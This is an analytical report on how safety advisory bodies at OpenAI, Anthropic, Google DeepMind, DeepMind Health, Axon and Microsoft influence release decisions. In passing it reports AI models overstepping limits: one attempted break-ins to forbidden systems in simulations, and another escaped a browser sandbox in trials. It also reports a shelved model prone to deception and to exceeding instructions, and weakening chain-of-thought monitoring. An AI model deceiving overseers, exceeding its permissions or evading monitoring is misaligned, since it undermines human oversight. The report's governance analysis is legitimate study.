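OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needs a broader approach than the current framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wants before large training runs. Its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 version therefore appears to remain in force in early December.

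OpenAI has also added rules outside the framework. Under the monitoring system it described in August, a serious security alert during training goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This gives on-call staff clearer authority to stop a training run than the SAG has to stop a release.

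### The SAG in the Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026, gives the SAG a much smaller role. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under the new document, OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". That qualifier may apply only to the experts, but if it also applies to the SAG, OpenAI could comply without consulting the group. Outside experts may assist the SAG. The group and several executives may propose changes to the document, but the legal department runs that process.

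Not For Private Gain called the document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The omissions it listed include the SAG's responsibility for threat models, for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and for judging safeguards. These omissions matter because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the framework it wrote for the law. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on the SAG's role for more detail on release decisions. It is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable.

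But the newer document is broader than the older framework in two ways, so "watered-down" is only partly right. It covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the older framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

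The SAG can only be as well informed as the people who write its reports. In 2023, a dedicated preparedness team ran the tests and compiled the results into these reports. The 2025 decision-making rules do not mention the team, so OpenAI could reorganise it without changing the written procedure.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to research on AI that improves itself.

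OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for all three risk areas report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web published the denial on 18 August. The Next Web noted that nobody disputed how the work was divided among senior staff. The remaining dispute is largely about whether those people still form a team.

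Specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner than a separate department would, but they also work in teams that are trying to finish a product, which may influence what they report to the SAG. If nobody below Jain compares the cyber results with the biological ones, the SAG may be one of the first groups to see them together.

### Astra's Critical designation

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, which makes it the best public test of the procedure so far. On the evening of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Under the framework, the SAG is supposed to make that assessment. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion, which was based on internal tests and expert assessments, only to "us". The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had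 not disclosed who decided to slow work on the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation firm on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

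As evidence on safeguards, OpenAI then reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in tests where people tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also reported that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. At first it would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, a limit reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

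Evidence like this belongs in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and the SAG can recommend limited access as a condition. But the announcement does not mention the SAG, the chief executive or the SSC. OpenAI could have published the same text whether the SAG proposed these exact terms, asked for a longer delay and was overruled, or had no part in leadership's decision.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its larger runs for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before the formal designation. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising its protections instead of taking them from an updated framework.

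In OpenAI's defence, the framework does not require the company to publish the new standards in it, and OpenAI had introduced stricter requirements before it restarted the large run. But OpenAI wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that it had treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the duty to halt would have begun in early August, while some work on Astra continued. The SAG is responsible for overseeing compliance with the framework, so it should have had a view on whether a partial pause was enough, but that view is not public.

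### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. Jain's reasons, as summarised in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), were that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

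Deception can affect the SAG's advice even though it is not one of the framework's three areas. For a model with High or Critical capability, the Safeguards Report has to address the danger that the model itself causes harm. One argument OpenAI accepts in that report is that the model has shown very few signs of deception. Poor results on alignment tests would weaken that argument and could lead the SAG to find the safeguards insufficient.

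So the decision could have come out of the SAG's procedure, but the public record does not show who made it or whether the SAG gave any advice. Jain explained the decision and could also have made it, because the framework allows the chief executive to delegate release decisions. Beaumont reported that researchers had raised concerns, but those concerns could have reached leadership through the SAG or by another route.

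Jackson credited OpenAI for holding the model back but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A stronger SAG would not answer that objection, because its members would still work for OpenAI. The framework's promise to publish reasons does not answer it either, because the promise covers major releases. If the SAG persuades the chief executive to shelve a model, OpenAI does not have to publish anything about it.

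## Councils of outside experts at DeepMind Health, Google, Axon and OpenAI

Outside experts risk less by speaking bluntly than the SAG's members do, but whether the public hears their views depends mostly on the terms they accept when they join.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, opened a healthcare division in February 2016 and announced a panel of independent reviewers with it. The division was working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on an app called Streams. The app alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests pointed to acute kidney injury, which often has no early symptoms. Streams contained no AI and displayed alerts from a standard National Health Service formula. But it needed patient records, and the company handling them belonged to the same group as Google.

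According to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), DeepMind gave the panel's nine reviewers a yearly budget of £50,000, their own secretariat, and the right to hire any expert without the company's approval. The reviewers signed no secrecy agreement and could speak freely to the press. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year.

Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder behind the arrangement, wrote in the same report that he wanted people "who could be angry and critical". He had not known any of them before, and he admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading to accept the lack of a secrecy agreement. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to copy the model.

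DeepMind still chose the panel's first members and paid its costs, and the panel's £50,000 budget was far smaller than that of Meta's Oversight Board. But the panel did a lot with the money, commissioning a legal opinion, security tests of the Streams app and the data centre, and a study of how staff would use the app on the wards.

The panel's first report came out in July 2017, two days after Britain's privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free deal, under which DeepMind had received the records of 1.6 million patients, was unlawful. The panel agreed that the original agreement lacked clarity but found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts, according to IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. The two were answering different questions, since the regulator ruled on whether the deal was lawful and the panel on whether DeepMind had kept to its contracts.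 The panel may also have been more lenient because the company paid it.

After a press briefing on the report, Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data, despite having special access to its systems and staff.

DeepMind answered both annual reports in writing. In the first reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health conceded that "this has not been an easy ride." One month after the first report, which covered public involvement, the company began consulting patients and the public, together with the pollster Ipsos MORI and two other firms. The timing suggests that the panel had some influence, though DeepMind had been holding events for patients since 2016.

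In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) revisited its earlier concerns and set out twelve principles for health technology companies, including reasonable profits, fair competition and a culture in which staff can raise concerns without fear. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against all twelve every year.

In that report, the reviewers said that even after detailed conversations with the company, they could not say how, or whether, it meant to earn a profit. It might plan to sell its products abroad, build Alphabet's reputation or make no money at all. They urged the company to tell the public its plans, because people would otherwise assume the worst.

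The panel also asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered DeepMind Health to break a promise. DeepMind Health assured patients on its website that their data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet a breast-screening research project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel accepted that this cloud was very secure and asked the company to explain in simple language what the promise covered. It also recommended finding ways to make voluntary commitments stay in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

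In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" on the company's behalf. Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It said the panel had suited a British business but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global one. Critics accused DeepMind of breaking its promise about Google, and the company replied that the hospitals still controlled their patients' data.

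The panel ended before it could carry out the first yearly assessment against its own principles. Its existence was one of the voluntary commitments it had worried about in June, so it could do nothing to prevent this in November. A clause in the hospitals' contracts requiring DeepMind to get their consent before dropping the panel might have helped.

### Google's council of nine days

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The company had published AI principles the year before, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The council's eight members were to consider hard questions under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to hold four meetings in 2019 and publish a summary of the discussions.

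More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because the dispute over military work was recent. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew after four days. On 4 April, before the members had met, Google dissolved the council, telling the news site Vox that the council could not function as the company had wanted.

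Google wanted a range of political views on the council, and there is a case for that. A council that advises on face recognition will deal with questions on which the public disagrees, and members whom the company's employees like are not necessarily independent. But Google chose all eight members itself and announced them together, without first asking the employees who had forced it to write the principles. It also gave the council no power that might have made it worth defending. With four meetings a year, the members would have struggled even to learn which products were coming.

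The employees had no seat on the council or formal say in it, yet they ended it in just over a week. They had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because Google needed their work and goodwill. The council would probably have had less influence in its planned year than they did.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces, set up its ethics board in 2018 and let the board publish its advice. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. The board said that even a more accurate system would need proven benefits and the consent of the communities where police used it.

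Axon agreed and announced that it would not sell face-matching products for its body cameras for the time being, though it would continue its research. This was a real concession, since its customers might well have bought such a product. It was also fairly easy to make, because Axon had no such product on sale and received a good deal of praise for its restraint.

The concession had no end date and no condition for lifting it. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, criticised the company for going ahead without enough public debate and outside scrutiny. Most of the board's members had already left over a different product.

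That product was a drone carrying a Taser. For about a year the board discussed a small pilot in which police would use such drones in narrowly defined situations. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against the pilot. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools, a plan that went much further than the pilot the board had just rejected.

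The board objected in public. On 5 June, Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, paused the project and said he regretted that some advisers had chosen to withdraw. Nine members explained their resignations in a joint statement the next day. They doubted that the drones could stop mass shootings and objected to the plan's surveillance of schools. They also no longer trusted Axon to treat the board as a partner.

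Accounts differ on the size of the board. Schuett and colleagues counted eleven members, but an 8–4 vote needs twelve. The accounts agree that nine members resigned. Only eight had opposed the pilot, so at least one of the nine had probably supported it. A member could reasonably favour a cautious police trial and still refuse to be associated with a plan for drones in schools announced a week after a massacre.

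Axon was free to reject the vote, and it did. The same objections, made publicly and followed by resignations, then helped to stop the project within days, though Smith only paused it and did not cancel it. It's difficult to tell how much the board's protest contributed, because the pause and the resignations came almost together and many people outside the board were also appalled by the plan. Axon later formed a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and again chose the members itself.

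In 2019 the board told Axon not to start something. In 2022 the board was divided, and the chief executive had a favourite project that a national tragedy seemed to justify. These circumstances probably explain the difference between the two years far better than the quality of the advice does.

### OpenAI's Expert Council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, when families and regulators were asking what long conversations with ChatGPT did to vulnerable teenagers. The members study psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on young people. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that they would "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI. They would meet regularly and discuss topics such as how a model should behave in sensitive situations.

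OpenAI kept the power to decide, writing in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It had already made the same point in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, where it gave the council the role of advising on product, research and policy. OpenAI does not promise in either text to respond to the council's advice or to let the members publish it.

OpenAI gave only one example of the experts' influence, and it is modest. When the company designed parental controls, it consulted individual experts about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their child might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of the messages. This was useful, since a clumsy message could make a family's crisis worse, but OpenAI had already decided to build the controls.

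On the day OpenAI announced the council, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026. The members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age check. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT.

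It is unclear whether the council held a formal vote. The Decoder's summary mentions one, but its article describes only unanimous resistance. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also describes a unanimous warning by the eight members. The distinction matters less because a vote has no effect under the council's mandate.

OpenAI went ahead with the feature. The council had no vote, but its second concern proved well founded. Engadget reported that the age check at one point mistook about 12% of underage users for adults, an error that would have let them in.

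The company postponed the launch twice, then put the plan on hold indefinitely in late March 2026. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company said it had done so to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. The council had warned about similar effects in January.

But the council was one pressure among several. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also credited employees and investors. OpenAI had also shut down its video app Sora earlier that week, and *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) linked the chatbot decision to an effort to drop what executives called peripheral projects. A company short of computing power and worried about its reputation might have abandoned an erotic chatbot even without the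 council's advice.

The timing suggests that OpenAI did not simply follow the council's advice. OpenAI knew the council's view in January and kept working on the feature for about two more months. During that time, the failures of the age check became known, investors grew uneasy and the Wall Street Journal reported the council's warning. The advice may have had more influence after the newspaper reported it than when the council gave it at the meeting.

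*OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health, October 2025) reported that the council had eight members, from institutions including Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's website listed only six, and the members from those two universities were missing. They may have resigned over the adult mode, taken other work or left for private reasons. OpenAI gave no explanation in the announcement, which still carried its original date.

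### The October 2026 letter and the Mission Advisory Council

Even less is known about another OpenAI advisory body, the Mission Advisory Council. Its name became more widely known on 8 October 2026, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni published the letter they had addressed to it, the SSC and the SAG after their dismissal. They wrote to the three bodies "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The council appears to have no public charter or list of members, and it is unclear whether its members come from outside the company.

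The letter ended by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere, with clear rules about what employees may share.

The letter's second recommendation called on OpenAI and its competitors not to go ahead with developments that would further weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, as long as they depend on it for safety. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. The method stops working if models reason in a form that people can't follow. Korbak had been investigating why the monitoring had become less effective in the Astra models.

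OpenAI agreed with the recommendations, and an unnamed research leader agreed "strongly" in an internal memo, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The memo also denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that all three advisers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

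The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, the research organisation examining the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, and according to the letter, she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't determine who is right.

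OpenAI accepted all three of the letter's recommendations within days, but its response to the first suggests that acceptance rates are a poor measure of influence. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which work on site within an agreed scope and under rules on conflicts of interest, publication and disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

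Some restrictions are reasonable, since evaluators may see security flaws and trade secrets. The pilot also addresses the most immediate fear expressed in the letter, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. But OpenAI had made the promise before the letter, so the pilot isn't evidence that the letter had any effect. At most, the publicity may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

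The letter was also addressed to an odd group of recipients if its writers wanted a decision. Of the three, only the SSC can halt a release. The writers asked for the letter to circulate widely inside OpenAI and put it on the internet. Their more important audience may have been the colleagues they had left behind, who have the same kind of influence that Google's employees had in 2019.

### OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission

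By contrast, OpenAI published the full report of its Nonprofit Commission. The commission dealt with philanthropy rather than safety, but the publication shows that the company can release outside advice when it wants to. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) appointed four advisers, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a doctor and former head of a large Californian health foundation. Ross later joined the Expert Council. The commission was to gather views from communities and submit its findings to the board within 90 days.

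Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the commission was only partly about philanthropy. OpenAI was still trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control, which required the approval of California's attorney general. Appointing four respected public figures, several of them well known in California, could help it win that approval.

The commission did not endorse that plan. It wanted the nonprofit to stay in control because AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. OpenAI had already announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control, so by July this advice was no longer unwelcome. The commission may have influenced the company privately before then, but the attorneys general had far more leverage.

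The board responded in July 2025 with a statement of three short paragraphs (OpenAI, 2025). The directors thanked the commission and called its work "valuable input", but did not accept or reject any of its recommendations. A day later, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for community organisations, in the spirit of the report. To find out what happened to the rest of the recommendations, readers have to compare them with what the nonprofit has done since.

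Even so, they can do that, but nobody outside OpenAI can do it for the Expert Council, whose subject is arguably more urgent. The security reasons for secrecy hardly apply here, because it's hard to see how anyone could misuse a psychologist's opinion that teenagers will get around an age check.

### Resignation and publication

An adviser without a vote can still make their advice harder for a company to ignore. Resignation and publication both work by bringing in people who have power over the company, such as customers, investors, regulators and staff. Neither will achieve much if none of those people care.

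Resignation works best when several people leave together, over one decision, and explain why. Axon's advisers did all of this while the project was already in the news. Acquisti left Google's council early and alone, and the employees' petition probably did far more damage. When names disappear from a website without explanation, as two did from OpenAI's Expert Council, the public can't tell whether the members left in protest or were just too busy.

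A member can resign only once, though, and loses all access by doing so. The harshest critics are likely to leave first, which makes the council milder and leaves the company free to choose their replacements. Threatening to resign may therefore achieve more than resigning. An adviser who privately tells the chief executive that she will leave and explain why if the launch goes ahead might change the decision without anyone else hearing about it. The threat won't work if she has signed an agreement not to disclose her reasons, or if the company would be glad to see her go.

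Publishing has the advantage that advisers can do it again the next year, so DeepMind's reviewers could return to their earlier concerns and report what the company had done about them. Others could also use what the reviewers published. For example, a hospital negotiating a contract for Streams in summer 2018 could read that independent experts were worried about lock-in and about orders from Alphabet, and could ask for protection against both.

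But an annual report is too slow to stop a product launch. OpenAI took about two months after the January briefing to shelve the adult mode, and many decisions about models take less time. Advisers who want to affect a particular release need permission to publish at short notice, or at least to state publicly that they advised against it, which they could do without revealing any test results.

Companies may worry that advisers who are free to talk will learn less, because staff will be careful around them. Suleyman thought instead that the panel would create "a safe space for critical comment" where DeepMind could admit its mistakes, and the reviewers said the company was very open with them. One friendly panel over two years isn't much evidence, and a developer with dangerous security flaws to hide has better reasons for caution than a maker of hospital software. But DeepMind used a simple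 pledge instead of a secrecy agreement, and its panel still saw the company's systems, questioned its staff and published unwelcome questions about its owner.

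## Who is consulted and who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members are also outsiders. They elect most of the company's directors, a power that DeepMind's reviewers and Axon's advisers never had. Anthropic also briefs and consults them on safety, but that role gives them much less control over any particular model.

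### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not think this was enough, because the law permits directors to strike that balance but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides the shareholders. The trust is meant to fill that gap.

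The trust has five seats, for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined. Anthropic later presented Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as the newest member. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

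Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's binding power. Through a special class of stock, the trust can generally elect and remove four of the seven directors. The stock carries no other vote on general shareholder matters. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters, so they control the election of the other three directors.

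The trust's right to elect four directors gives it less power if it leaves a seat empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one of the four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. On 7 October, more than four months later, the trust had still not filled it. Filling it would have given the trust a majority on the board. Instead, the board had three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

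The trust's power is also limited under the new structure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted that one of the trust's seats has additional approval requirements. If the trust failed to meet them, it would be one director short of a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds give that view some support, because they are in law, economics and health, and the trustees would need help to judge a disputed test of a model's hacking abilities.

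### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

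Their main document is the Risk Report, which covers the dangers of Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for continuing. Staff experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about "any downstream deployment or development plans". After they approve the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the trust, with their decisions and the internal criticism.

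Anthropic's policy does not require it to tell anyone outside management about an ordinary training or release decision beforehand. The company must regularly brief the trust on training, test results and protections, so the trustees may well learn of a planned model, but no briefing has to come before a particular decision. The October 2024 version did require the company to share its decision and the underlying reports with the board and the trust before moving forward.

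Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If a model comes out between two reports, the officer still has to approve the relevant decisions. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy does not require Anthropic to seek the trustees' opinion of that analysis before the launch.

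The trust has the power to block in one case. Anthropic may argue that its models add little danger because other developers' models pose much the same risks. If this argument, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to move forward, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

The exception is well chosen, because "our competitors are doing it too" is the easiest argument for a company under commercial pressure to believe. But the policy does not name anyone to decide whether that argument played a major or minor role, and it leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An officer who considers the role minor can therefore approve the report with the chief executive, without a vote by the trust. The board and the trust would see the report afterwards and could object to the officer's interpretation.

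### Outside review at the trust's request

In April 2026, the trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, to approve the choice of reviewers and to receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic's notes on the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). The right to request a review may be the most useful, because it gives the five part-time trustees access to expertise they lack. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details.

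The review comes late, though, because Anthropic has up to a week after submitting the report to the board and the trust to send it to the reviewers, and asks them to comment within 30 days. If the company approved a report and released a model on the same day, the public could be using the model for five weeks before the reviewers published. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust see the report, and that it may require this later.

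Anthropic must also commission a review, even if no one requests one, when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The trust can decide on its own that a report leaves out too much, but a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

All these rights rest on a voluntary policy that the board can amend, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The board could therefore listen to the trustees' objections and still remove their right to approve reports. The trustees' remedy would be to replace directors, which is a drastic response to a change of wording, but the possibility probably discourages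 the board from trying.

Who decides also matters more than it did in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the field to less careful ones. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but missing protections no longer commit it to doing so, and a critic who wants a pause has to persuade the people in charge.

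### What the prospectus settles

Two commentators drew opposite conclusions from the prospectus. According to the summary of Sharma's Fortune article, the filing "shows who can pause a release". Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

Frazier is right about the prospectus, and Sharma's evidence helps to show it. The release process that Sharma takes from the filing has no named decision-maker. The Frontier Red Team examines each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case, and may delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight. Sharma relies on a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to identify who makes the final decision. An investor who reads both documents can work out that the chief executive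 and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. The prospectus by itself establishes who elects the directors and that the company may hold a model back.

Anthropic amended the prospectus twice in the following two weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the first amendment, of 2 November, left the governance structure unchanged. The amendment added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently meet" the policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of progress. In the second amendment, of 10 November, the company stated that it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Neither addition names a person or body with the power to stop a release.

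The finding could still affect the trust, because the same threshold makes a model "highly capable" and can make an outside review compulsory. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the second amendment, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. This leaves a gap in the policy, since the duty to commission a review may not apply if the company as a whole has met the threshold but no single model has. The trust could avoid the question by requesting a review.

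The trust can also influence a model's release through the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, named the two members of the safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust elected both, although this is an inference in Liddell's case. If they wanted to hold back a model and management disagreed, they would need two more votes for a majority on a full board of seven. The four directors the trust can elect would be enough. The trustees cannot give those directors orders about a release, but they can replace them afterwards.

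### Google DeepMind's two councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has two internal management committees that advise on AI safety and responsibility. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post from April 2025, describes the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, as a group that analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired at the time, evaluates research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles and advises the teams involved. The post does not list the other members of either council.

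Both councils appear from that description to be advisers, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) also gives them a part in approvals. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protections. When tests suggest that a model is close to such a level, the laboratory draws up a response plan, which an appropriate governance body must review and approve. The framework lists the two councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies, but does not assign particular decisions to any of them.

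Before general release, developers must also write a safety case for any model that has reached a critical level. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can be released only after the appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these checks to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such models might do damage before any customer sees them.

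On paper, this arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's, because a release should stop if the body withholds approval, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can release a model without waiting for the SAG. Yet the AGI Safety Council approves plans in the framework and only makes recommendations in the post published two months later. Perhaps it approves plans for dangerous models and gives advice on everything else, which would be sensible. The framework does not explain what happens if a council refuses and Google's leadership wants to go ahead. Google DeepMind revises the framework often, and a later version may divide these tasks differently.

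### Microsoft's Aether Committee

Microsoft set up its Aether Committee in 2017. The name stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research, and the members came from the company's engineering, research, consulting and legal departments. Aether studied difficult uses of AI and made recommendations to senior leaders, who kept the power to decide.

Microsoft is one of the few companies to have claimed that advice from its advisory committee, Aether, cost it money. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped to lead Aether, told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018 that "significant sales have been cut off". He said that in other cases Microsoft had written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using the product for face recognition. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported his remarks.

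If this is accurate, Aether had a good deal of authority for a committee without a vote. A refused sale is better evidence of influence than a published principle, because the company gives up revenue. But Horvitz named no customers or amounts, and he was praising a committee he helped run. It is also unclear how many of those sales Microsoft would have refused anyway.

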